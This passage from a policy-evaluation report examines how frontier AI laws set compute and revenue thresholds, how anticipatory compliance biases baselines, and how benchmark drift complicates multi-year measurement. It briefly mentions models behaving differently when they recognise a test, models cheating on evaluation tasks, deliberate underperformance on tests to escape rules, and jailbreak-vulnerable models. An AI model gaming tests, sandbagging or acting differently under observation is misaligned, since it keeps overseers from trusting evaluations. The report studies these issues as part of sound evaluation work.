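The rule of thumb covers only pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, for example with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks correctly. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that this later training once made up about 1% of total training compute and that industry observers now put it at 10% to 20%. California counts later training toward its threshold. A model pretrained with 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations therefore stays below the threshold if later training makes up 10% of the total, which is then 9.4 × 10²⁵ operations,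 but crosses it if the share is 20%, which brings the total to 1.06 × 10²⁶.

Some of the rules for counting training computation are still unsettled. A developer may use one model to write training text for another, and it is unclear whether the computation used to write that text counts toward the second model's total. Training runs also fail and restart from a saved copy, so somebody has to decide whether to count the lost work. A model that went on learning after release would have no final total. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that states with the same threshold could settle these questions differently, so a model could be covered in one state and exempt in another. An evaluator who pools the three states should record which counting rule applies in each.

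### Who can change the thresholds

The European threshold is a presumption. According to Caputo, a model counts as having systemic risk if evaluations show that it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that it does. Caputo expects the numerical threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it is the only clear cut-off in the test. The Commission must update the criteria as the technology changes.

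California's threshold is in the statute, so only the legislature can change it. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates by 1 January 2027 and every year after. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the Act, lists what the department must consider, including whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The department must also align its recommendations with any federal definition that fits the Act's purposes. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have gone further by having a state agency update the definition by regulation every year.

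*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York gave rulemaking power to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes this as a power to adopt rules that implement the Act. Such a power would not normally let an office replace a number that the legislature wrote into the law, but an evaluator should ask the office how it reads its mandate. In Illinois, the General Assembly would have to amend the law to change such a number, unless the signed Act delegates the decision.

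The $500 million revenue test for the heavier state duties counts the combined revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. In California, a smaller company that passes only the compute threshold has to produce a much simpler transparency report, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. It also has to report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework. A study of incident reporting should therefore include these smaller companies, while a study of safety frameworks should leave them out.

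These definitions may well change during an evaluation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report on how to implement the Californian law, says the state still has to decide, among other things, which companies the law should cover.

### More models above the line

Chips get cheaper and faster, and developers spend more on them, so a threshold set at a fixed number of operations covers more models every year. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls this "scope creep" and presents the yearly review as the remedy. The Carnegie Endowment reported in October 2025 that outside analysts put only a few models above 10²⁶ operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and that other major developers would probably follow soon. A July 2026 article on the legal commentary site Mondaq still puts the number at a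 "handful". It cites a projection of about 30 models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, without naming the analysts who made it. At that rate, the number would nearly double every year between 2027 and 2030.

The projection counts models, but the state laws place duties on developers. A company with six models above the threshold adds six to the projection but only one to the number of covered developers. That number will still grow, but probably more slowly than the projected number of models.

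The European threshold is ten times lower and covers more of the market. Caputo noted in early 2025 that GPT-4 and similar models, which began to appear in 2023, already qualified. A European evaluator should therefore expect a larger and more varied group from the start. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, and an up-to-date list would settle most questions about which models count in Europe.

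An amendment to SB 1047 was meant to limit this growth by restricting the bill to models whose training compute also cost at least $100 million. As computing becomes cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so a model needs more operations to meet the cost test. The test therefore excludes some of the models that a fixed threshold of operations would cover.

### Capable models below the line

Developers can also build more capable models without using more training compute. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Such a model performs better on many tasks when it has more time, and the compute it uses while answering is not part of its training. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini would almost certainly have been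 below SB 1047's threshold. They add that another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in those subjects within months.

Distillation has a similar effect, because a small model trained on a large model's outputs can acquire much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. Epoch AI judged in September 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year. A company's newest and most capable model may therefore be less likely to cross the threshold than the one before it.

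Models below the 10²⁶ threshold can still be risky. The Carnegie Endowment gives the example of DeepSeek, whose latest models in October 2025 fell below it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. An evaluator who measured only covered models could find that their safeguards had improved but miss that users had moved to models like these.

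California's Act defines a frontier developer as anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. On a plain reading, a company that crosses the threshold once remains a frontier developer even if its next model falls below it. The company would not need a transparency report for the smaller model, and the Act only encourages companies to report incidents with models below the threshold. Incident reports could then decline because the company's customers had moved to a model for which reporting is voluntary. The evaluator therefore needs to record separately which companies are covered and which of their models are.

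### When nobody publishes the number

No public estimates of training compute appear to exist for the closed frontier models of 2026. Even an outsider who knows a developer's hardware well may not be able to tell whether a model is covered. The 20,000 chips in the earlier example perform 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days and 1.04 × 10²⁶ in 150 days, so someone who knows everything except the length of the run cannot tell which side of the American threshold the model falls on.

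The evaluator can infer which developers are regulated from what they publish. A company that publishes a document to comply with the Californian Act, as Anthropic did with its Frontier Compliance Framework, evidently considers itself covered. A voluntary document is weaker evidence. According to the Mondaq article, OpenAI released a voluntary Frontier Governance Framework in 2026, designed to align with the requirements of all three states. A developer outside the law could publish something similar to reassure its customers.

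It therefore makes sense to sort developers into three groups, certainly covered, probably covered and unknown, and to calculate the result with and without the doubtful cases. If the conclusion changes, readers should know that it depends on a guess about compute. New disclosure rules might help a little. In November 2026 an expert panel convened by Governor Newsom recommended that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Requiring developers to disclose each model's training compute would help evaluators more, and developers already need that figure to know whether the law applies to them.

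### How newcomers can reverse a result

Suppose a law covers five developers, and each scores 70 out of 100 on some measure of safety practice in the year before the law applies. A year later each scores 74, but five other companies have crossed the compute threshold, and each of them scores 50. The average for covered developers is now (5 × 74 + 5 × 50) / 10 = 62, a fall of 8 points even though all five original developers improved.

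The evaluator can split the change into two parts:

change in the average = improvement of the original members + newcomers' share × (newcomers' score − original members' new score)

In the example this gives 4 + 0.5 × (50 − 74) = 4 − 12 = −8. The conduct of the companies already covered raised the average by 4 points, and the entry of new companies lowered it by 12. The newcomers may have improved as well. If they scored 44 the year before, when the law didn't cover them, all ten companies improved even though the average for covered developers fell.

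Actual companies differ enough for this to happen. SaferAI scored twelve safety frameworks, and the best and worst were more than 25 percentage points apart, so a few low scorers joining the group could easily outweigh a year of progress among the others.

There are several ways to deal with the problem, and they give different results for the same data. To compare them, suppose also that a newcomer's model has replaced one of the original developers' models among the five most capable, and that the original five developers still handle 90% of the use of covered models.

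| Method | Result in the example | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all covered developers | 70 → 62 | How good is practice among the companies now under the law? | Whether any company changed |
| Fixed panel of the original developers | 70 → 74 | Did the companies that the law covered from the start improve? | Everyone who came later |
| Separate results for newcomers | 50 in their first year | How do companies perform when the law first reaches them? | Whether the law changed them, unless there are earlier scores |
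| Developers of the five most capable models | 70 → 69.2 | How good is practice at the frontier? | Which companies moved in or out of the top five |
| Weighting by use | 70 → 71.6 | How good is practice behind the model that a typical user meets? | Risky models with few users, and use inside the company |

A fixed panel is the best basis for estimating the law's effect because it compares the same companies before and after the law takes effect. But it becomes less representative every year. If the projection of 200 models is roughly right, a panel from 2026 could account for a small part of the regulated industry by 2030. Companies may also merge or stop training large models, and if an evaluator drops them without comment, the panel will include only the companies that remain. The report should therefore keep the original list, with a note on what became of each company.

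Companies that become regulated later should have a separate data series, starting on the date each one enters. To tell whether regulation changed these companies, evaluators need scores from before they crossed the threshold, so it is worth collecting data on companies that seem likely to cross it within a year or two. California's definition makes this more urgent because it includes companies that have begun training a frontier model and intend to pass the threshold, so the law can cover a company months before the public hears of its model.

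A constant capability rank suits a legislature that wants to know whether the most powerful systems are managed carefully, whoever makes them. The result depends on the index used to rank the models, and it can change simply because a careless company overtook a careful one. Weighting models by use helps measure everyday harms such as bad advice, which become more common with more users. It is a poor guide to catastrophic risk, since a single group could do great damage with a little-used model. It also requires usage data, which developers may not share and which may not exist for open-weight models.

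A good report would present the fixed panel's results first, show the newcomers' results beside them, and give the average for all covered developers only with the number of companies it includes. The evaluator should commit to this choice before seeing the results, because in the example a supporter of the law could correctly cite a rise of 4 points and an opponent a fall of 8.

### Whether to regulate by compute or by company

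Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law should cover large AI developers as organisations and should not use compute as a trigger at all. Their sample clause covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office, and he now works at OpenAI, which such a law would cover.

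Their main argument is that companies change more slowly than models, so legislators would have to revise the trigger less often. They compare AI with banking, where many rules depend on the size or type of the institution. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Drug regulation works product by product because what a manufacturer does after shipping a medicine rarely makes it riskier. A widely used AI system is more like the bank's product, since its safety depends on continuous monitoring.

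They add that some risks have little to do with any particular model. A company might let a foreign state steal a valuable training method, or hire someone who sabotages its internal systems. Rules that apply to companies rather than models also avoid having to define what counts as a new model, because a developer could report at regular intervals on dangerous capabilities it has found anywhere in its systems.

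Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss two objections to using a spending threshold to decide which developers to regulate. The first is that a developer might divide its spending among several legal entities to stay below the threshold. They reply that courts and regulators have long experience with such manoeuvres, which would be obvious among so few companies. The second, more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies far below any spending threshold. They concede that they have no very good answer to this, although they think the largest developers would need special rules even then.

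The argument for a compute test is that regulators can observe compute. Caputo explains that large training runs need scarce chips and a great deal of energy, so governments can find out who is preparing one. For several years, the amount of compute also predicted a model's general performance fairly well, which let regulators anticipate the next advance and leave smaller companies alone. Caputo argues that this link weakens as developers turn to reasoning at run time. But the test is still simple, because a developer can estimate the compute of a planned run, whereas a company that uses AI throughout its business could argue for months about which of its engineers work on "AI research and development".

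A trigger based on what a model can do would seem more direct than either, but developers could manipulate it. Leicht warns in *A Moving Target* that a developer might make its model underperform on the tests to escape the rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that companies would avoid looking for dangerous properties if finding them brought new duties.

Company-based coverage would give evaluators a steadier group to study, since membership would be settled once a year and a developer's models would be either all covered or all exempt. More companies would still enter the group as spending on AI rises, because the $1 billion threshold is fixed. Private companies don't have to publish their research budgets, so outsiders might have as much trouble verifying membership as they do now.

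Compute-based coverage leaves more doubt about which developers are regulated, but it lets evaluators compare one company's models above and below the threshold. This would show whether the developer takes more care where the law requires it. However, if the company puts all its models through the same procedures, the comparison will show no difference, even if the company adopted those procedures because of the law.

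The state laws already combine the two approaches. Compute and revenue determine which developers are covered, and many of the duties apply to the whole company, such as those on governance, security and internal use of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a compute trigger with company-wide duties as a sensible intermediate step. An evaluator of these laws can therefore treat the company as the regulated party for most purposes and check coverage model by model only for transparency and incident reports.

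### Comparing developers on either side of a threshold

In other fields, evaluators often compare cases just above and just below a cut-off, a design known as regression discontinuity. If students with 60 marks or more receive a scholarship, those with 59 and those with 60 are nearly alike in ability, so a later difference in their careers is probably due to the scholarship. The comparison works because thousands of students take the exam and none can choose to score exactly 60.

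There are far too few AI developers for this. An evaluator might find three companies just above the threshold and three just below it. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two averages extends about 23 points in either direction, which is too wide to detect the 4-point improvement in the earlier example.

Developers can also choose which side of a threshold they fall on, because they plan the size of a training run in advance. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that developers may have an incentive to keep their models just below a threshold. A company could stop a run early, or use less compute for training and let the model reason for longer when people use it. California wants developers to know before training whether the law will cover them, which is sensible for legal certainty but makes this choice easier.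 Companies that deliberately stay below the threshold are likely to differ from those that cross it, for instance because they expect the duties to cost them more. Being close to the threshold therefore doesn't make uncovered developers equivalent to covered ones, though they may still be useful for comparison in other study designs.

The revenue test is harder to manipulate, since few companies would give up sales to avoid writing a safety framework. The date it takes effect is also predictable. A frontier developer whose revenue passes $500 million for the first time in 2026 takes on the heavier Californian duties in January 2027, and an evaluator who expects this can record the developer's practices beforehand. With one or two such companies a year, evaluators could build a set of case studies, documenting in some detail what each company added when the duties began and asking its staff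 whether they would have added it anyway.

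## Dating the baseline when companies comply early

Evaluators need to know what each covered developer did before the law could have influenced it. Companies may act long before a law applies, so a baseline measured the day before it applies may be too late. OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework on 27 May 2026, the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The duty to publish a safety framework in Illinois begins on 1 January 2028, 584 days later. An evaluator who checks OpenAI on 31 December 2027 and again in mid-2028 will find a framework both times and may conclude that the law changed nothing.

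Anticipatory compliance means changes that companies make because they expect a law. OpenAI's document may be only partly an example, because the company has had a safety framework since 2023 and California's law already required one. But OpenAI must have written the document before the House voted, so even a baseline from the day of the vote would be too late to exclude the bill's influence.

### When a law's influence can begin

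| Event | Why companies might act then | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | They learn which duties may be coming | California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed but which resembled later bills |
| Passage | The duties become likely | Illinois House vote, 27 May 2026 |
| Signature | The duties and their dates become law | Illinois, 6 July 2026 |
| Guidance | They learn how the regulator reads the law | European Commission guidelines on general-purpose models, 2025 |
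| Application | The duties become binding | California, 1 January 2026 |
| First enforcement | They see what a violation costs | In the EU, fines for providers of general-purpose models have been possible since 2 August 2026 |

The most important date is usually the one on which companies learn something they did not already know. In Illinois, they learned little from the governor's signature. The Senate had passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House had passed it 110 to 0. The Senate voted the week before the House, as Schweikert (2026) reported. The governor had also said he intended to sign, according to the magazine Governing. By the end of May, any developer following the bill could be nearly certain that it would become law.

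Guidance can change behaviour separately from the law. One developer on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, declared its model exempt from the EU's rules for general-purpose models because training it took fewer than 10²³ operations. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) points out that this threshold is not in the AI Act's definition. It comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, so the developer could hardly have made this claim before the guidelines appeared.

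Companies may also prepare for a date that later moves. The EU has postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2027 and 2028. A company that prepared for the original date may have finished more than a year before the requirements apply. Evaluators should therefore record both the date companies expected at the time and the final date.

The right starting point also depends on the duty. A developer can publish a framework or hire an auditor years early, but it can't report incidents through a state channel before the state creates it. The date of application is therefore a reasonable start for counting reports to the state, while the baseline for the internal team that detects incidents should be earlier.

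### How anticipation biases an estimate

Economists have studied this problem in other areas of law. Malani and Reif (2015), in *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation*, examined state caps on punitive damages, the sums that US courts award to punish a defendant. Caps reduce the legal risk of practising medicine, and in states that adopted them, the number of doctors per head began to rise well before adoption.

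In their model, an outcome depends on whether the law applies now and on whether people expect it to apply later:

y<sub>t</sub> = λ<sub>0</sub>d<sub>t</sub> + λ<sub>1</sub>E<sub>t</sub>[d<sub>t+1</sub>] + λ<sub>2</sub>E<sub>t</sub>[d<sub>t+2</sub>] + … + e<sub>t</sub>

Here y<sub>t</sub> is the outcome in year t, and d is 1 in years when the law applies and 0 otherwise. E<sub>t</sub> marks what people expect in year t, each λ is the size of an effect, and e<sub>t</sub> covers everything else.

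Suppose everyone foresees a permanent law. Having the law in force this year adds 10 points to a measure of safety practice, expecting it to apply next year adds 6, and expecting it to apply the year after adds 4. Once the law applies, all three effects add up to 20 points. In the year before, which serves as the baseline, the two expectations already add 10 points. An evaluator who compares these two years therefore reports an effect of 10 points, half the true figure.

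Malani and Reif found such a difference. When they ignored anticipation, they estimated that caps raised the number of doctors per head by 1.1%. When they treated the rise before adoption as anticipation, they estimated an increase of 1.5% to 2.6% after adoption, plus 0.9% to 1.9% in each of the two years before it.

One method gives each of the last few years before adoption its own term in the regression, which removes those years from the baseline. But the method needs a long series of data. In one study, its estimates were no longer statistically significant with fewer than four years of data on each side of adoption. Four years before California's law began to apply, GPT-4 was still more than a year from release and no developer had a safety framework.

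Anticipating a law can also make conduct worse before it applies. Malani and Reif cite research by Lueck and Michael on landowners who killed endangered species on their land before a law could stop them from building there. An AI developer might similarly rush out a model before a deadline. The EU's transition rules give developers some reason to do so. Models already on the market on 2 August 2025 have two more years to comply, and generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December to mark their output in machine-readable form.

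Suppose a developer normally tests a model for 30 days, cuts this to 15 for its last release before the law's deadline, and returns to 30 for the next one. Testing time appears to double under the law, but it has only returned to its usual level, and the law has made one release riskier. The rush also makes one release come earlier, so the following months have fewer releases than usual, which a critic could mistake for a slowdown in innovation. The evaluator should compare the new release with those from before the rush, and report the rushed release separately as a possible harm caused by the law.

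### The same data with four baselines

Suppose 10% of developers have a safety framework before any of them makes a public commitment. The share rises to 60% when a legislator introduces a bill, 80% when the governor signs it, 90% on the day the law takes effect and 100% six months later.

| Baseline | Share with a framework | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| Before any commitment | 10% | 90 points |
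| Introduction of the bill | 60% | 40 points |
| Signature | 80% | 20 points |
| Day of application | 90% | 10 points |

If there are ten developers, each 10-point step is one company. Depending on the baseline, an evaluation would credit the law for nine companies or for one.

The company that adopted a framework after the law was signed but before it applied probably did so to meet a legal deadline. The two that adopted one while the legislature was considering the bill may well have done so because of the bill. It is much harder to attribute the five frameworks adopted before there was a bill. Crediting the law for those makes sense only if the companies were trying to prepare for legislation or prevent it.

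The four estimates also don't account for the trend. If the rise from 10% to 60% took 20 months, the share was growing by 2.5 points a month and at that rate would have reached 100% after another 16 months without any law. An interrupted time series that ended later than that would put the law's effect at the end of the series at zero. That is probably too low, because the last companies to adopt a voluntary practice tend to be the least willing. The law may also keep companies from dropping their frameworks under competitive pressure, an effect that can't show up in a measure already at 100%.

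A reasonable report would give 20 points as the cautious estimate and 40 as the estimate that includes anticipation. It would leave the first 50 points unattributed without evidence of why those companies acted. Evaluators of the GDPR face a similar choice between starting from 2016, when the EU adopted it, and 2018, when it began to apply.

### What companies promised before the laws applied

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they agreed to test models for dangerous capabilities, protect model weights from theft, and publish reports on each model's abilities and limits. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, so they knew from the start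 that legislation might follow.

Developers began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish them, and four others joined later. Under the terms quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), signatories were to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

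The EU's Code of Practice followed in 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but the duties behind it are law, so a signature is weak evidence of what a company would do without regulation. Companies can also sign only part of it. *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (2025) records that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which a count of signatories would not show.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord complicates the choice of baseline for evaluating Illinois's yearly audits, which become compulsory in 2028. If the signatories hire auditors in 2027 because of the accord, comparing 2027 with 2028 will show little change.

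### Whether companies kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of those commitments. The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored 1 if its own public documents showed that it met the indicator, and 0 otherwise. The researchers used evidence up to 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

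The 16 companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, part of the difference comes from which companies signed early, not from the effect of signing.

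Some of the averages are easy to misread. The commitment on watermarking, which covers ways to identify AI-generated images and sound, has the highest average score, 92%. But half the companies make no models that produce images or sound, and most of those companies received full marks because the commitment did not apply to them. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%.

The study gives two average scores for the security of model weights, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The difference appears to come from Palantir, which the text lists at 0% and the table of scores lists at 100%. With Palantir at 0%, the average is 16.7%. Either average is the lowest for any of the eight commitments.

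A score of 0 means only that the researchers found no public evidence. The companies had promised to publish information under just one of the eight commitments, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Journalists at *MIT Technology Review* instead asked the first seven signatories what they had done after a year, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the answers also showed more progress on testing and watermarking than on sharing information with others.

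Neither study measured the companies before they signed, so neither can show what the commitments changed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did differently because of it. Their scores are still a useful baseline for California's law, because they describe the companies a year before the law applied and come with the evidence for each score.

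Evidence on the Seoul commitments is simpler, because anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. Signatories were to publish one before the Paris summit in February 2025. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies that had. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that at least twelve had published or announced one by November 2025, more than half of them that year. The other eight of the twenty signatories had not kept the promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of them, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, as having published no such framework. The other two were IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

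Having a framework also falls short of what the companies promised in Seoul. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, because their thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them. An evaluator who records only whether a framework exists would count these promises as kept.

### Would the companies have acted anyway?

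When a practice spreads before a law applies, companies may be preparing for the law, but legislators may also have based the law on the practice, since they often write into law what leading companies already do. For example, in a passage of California's Act quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of compliance cases, the legislature finds that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers reported consistently enough.

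Malani and Reif faced the same question and argued for anticipation from the history of the caps, without offering a test that sharply separates the two explanations. Doctors' organisations had concentrated on other reforms, and the caps were a response to events outside medicine, such as a large award against McDonald's over spilled coffee. The number of doctors had been rising before the caps, whereas a legislature worried about the supply of doctors would be more likely to act when the number was falling. Doctors could also see the reform coming. In Pennsylvania, the two largest local newspapers published 84 articles mentioning tort reform in the four years before the state adopted its cap.

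The first part of this argument doesn't work for AI. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, supports the three state laws as the basis of a national standard. A company is more likely to support a law that resembles what it already does, so OpenAI's framework and the state laws may be similar because each influenced the other.

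Events that suddenly change the chances of legislation can help test whether developers acted because they expected a law. If developers were publishing frameworks mainly because they expected a Californian law, the veto of SB 1047 in September 2024 should have slowed them down. Instead, most of the twelve frameworks appeared in the following year. This counts against Californian legislation as the main cause, but the Paris deadline fell in the same period and European rules were coming. Malani and Reif add that such events can show that expectations matter, but researchers can measure how much only if they also observe what people expected. Evaluators should therefore keep a monthly record of each bill's stage, the votes, and any published forecasts of whether it would pass.

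Companies' own explanations are useful but often include more than one reason. In a Hugging Face discussion, the owners of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 said they had withdrawn the models partly to tidy up their range and partly to prepare for the AI Act's requirements in 2026. The law evidently contributed, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company would have withdrawn the models without it. Board papers and budget requests from before the decision would be better evidence, because staff wrote them before anyone had a reason to explain the decision to the public.

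A practice is more likely to be a response to a law if the company has little other reason for it. All 16 companies in Wang and colleagues' study report what their models can do, but they would do that without a law because it helps them sell the models. Part of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework follows the wording of a California statute, which few customers would ask for.

On this evidence, the laws probably did little to prompt the first frameworks. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted theirs before the Seoul summit, whose commitments drew on them. The documents that companies wrote to match particular laws are clearly responses to legislation, at least in form. It is less clear whether legislation prompted the 2025 frameworks, and probably only evidence from inside the companies can show why they appeared when they did.

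### Saving the baseline before it disappears

An evaluator who decides in 2028 that the baseline should be May 2026 can use only what somebody saved at the time. For the study of safety frameworks, Zhu had to recover fourteen files from the Internet Archive and could not find three known versions anywhere. Only an English summary of Naver's 2024 framework was public, so some commitments in the next version look new even though the full 2024 text may already have contained them. An incomplete baseline like this makes later progress look larger than it was.

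The Hugging Face study shows the same problem across millions of documents. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues collected the platform's public models, datasets and applications created up to 2 September 2026, one month after the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. They searched about 4.2 million repository cards (the pages that describe a model, dataset or application), a million discussions and more than 70 million commits (recorded changes to files). Two people independently labelled all 3,332 matches. Many were false; for example, the search term "AIA" is also the code for the Arosi language.

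After removing false matches and texts in other languages, the researchers had 1,394 cards, 41 discussions and 132 commits that referred to the Act. The cards were about 0.03% of the total. About 81% of them included a statement about compliance or responsibility, often a sentence or two long, and these statements were more often about who was responsible than about how anyone complied. Fifteen discussions alleged violations, but one user started ten of them, and other users reported that user for spam in three cases.

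These figures cover only explicit mentions of the Act, and a developer can comply without naming it. They also come from one point in time, so they can't show whether mentions increased when the rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Commits and discussions carry dates, and the researchers removed those from after 2 September. The cards show the text as of the day the researchers downloaded them, which was as late as 27 September. If a developer created a model in 2023 and added a sentence about the Act to its card in September 2026, an evaluator who sorted the cards by model creation date would place that sentence about three years too early.

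The dated commits fill only a small part of this gap. The study collected their titles and messages but not the changes, so it could miss a compliance statement that a developer added under a title such as "update card". In model repositories, 1,012 cards mention the Act but only 40 commits do. Since the platform keeps earlier versions of files, a follow-up study could search the history of those cards to find when each first mentioned the Act.

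That would work only for repositories that are still public. During about three weeks of data collection, 2.2% of the models, 4.6% of the datasets and 7.3% of the applications became unavailable before the researchers could retrieve their commits, because the owners had deleted them, restricted access or made them private. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues note that some owners may restrict access to comply with the Act. The missing cases could therefore include some of the strongest reactions to the law.

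Evaluators should therefore start archiving when a legislator introduces the bill, and save a new set of copies at each later stage in the law's history. For the Illinois audits, this means recording now which developers already use outside auditors, what those auditors examine and why the developers hired them. By 2028 developers will have a legal reason to employ auditors, which will make it harder to establish why they first did so.

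## Keeping measurements comparable over several years

Dated copies preserve what a company wrote in 2026, but archiving test scores and incident counts doesn't make them comparable over time, because the organisations that produce them keep revising their tests, scoring rules and forms. An evaluator who compares a score from 2026 with one from 2028 assumes that both versions of the test would have given the same model the same score. If they wouldn't, part of the apparent change is instrument drift, a change in the readings without a change in the thing measured.

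Evaluators of AI laws need safety tests, such as measuring how often a model refuses dangerous requests, to see whether models became safer. They also need capability tests to see whether safeguards kept up with more powerful models or whether the law slowed development. Both kinds of test can mislead in the following ways.

| Problem | What happens | Does re-running an older model reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
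| Saturation | Scores come so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates models | No, the older model scores as before |
| Repaired or replaced items | The test becomes easier or harder | Yes |
| Changed scoring | The same answers receive different marks | Yes, and re-marking saved answers is enough |
| Changed test software | The program that gives the model its instructions and tools works differently | Yes |
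| Leakage | Test items get into the training data of later models | No, but new items of the same kind can |
| Different behaviour under test | A model recognises the test and acts differently from how it acts in ordinary use | No, this takes evidence from ordinary use |

### When a test runs out of difficult tasks

METR gives AI models tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long human experts need for each. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. It says nothing about how long the model itself works. METR assumes that success falls as tasks get longer, according to this curve:

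probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here t is the time a human needs, h is the time horizon, and β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 2 hours and β = 1, a model would have an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task and a 20% chance of completing an 8-hour one.

METR can't locate a model's time horizon without tasks that the model often fails, and it is running out of such tasks. In January 2026 it increased the number of tasks that take humans at least eight hours from 14 to 31. In its next progress report, METR (2026) already described the larger set as "nearly saturated". In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

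*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a test can't distinguish a bad model from an extremely bad one when both score 0%, just as it can't distinguish a good model from an extremely good one when both score 100%. Models improve quickly, so they spend little time between these extremes, where the test can compare them.

Saturation can make a law look harmful. Suppose the leading model scores 80, 86 and 92 out of 100 in the three months before a law applies, and 96 and 98 in the two months after. An interrupted time series projects 98 and 104, so the evaluator finds shortfalls of 2 and 6 points and may conclude that the law slowed progress, even though no model could have scored 104. On a safety test, saturation usually hides a law's benefits instead, because models that already refuse 99% of the test's requests can't show much improvement.

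METR has responded by building harder tests. It published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Such tasks leave models plenty of room to improve, but the scores depend on human judgement, so an evaluator who follows them for years must also check whether the raters' standards change.

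### New tasks and new test software

In the January 2026 revision, METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, often because a description was confusing or a model could easily cheat. The total rose from 170 to 228. METR also moved from its own test software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a program from the UK AI Security Institute.

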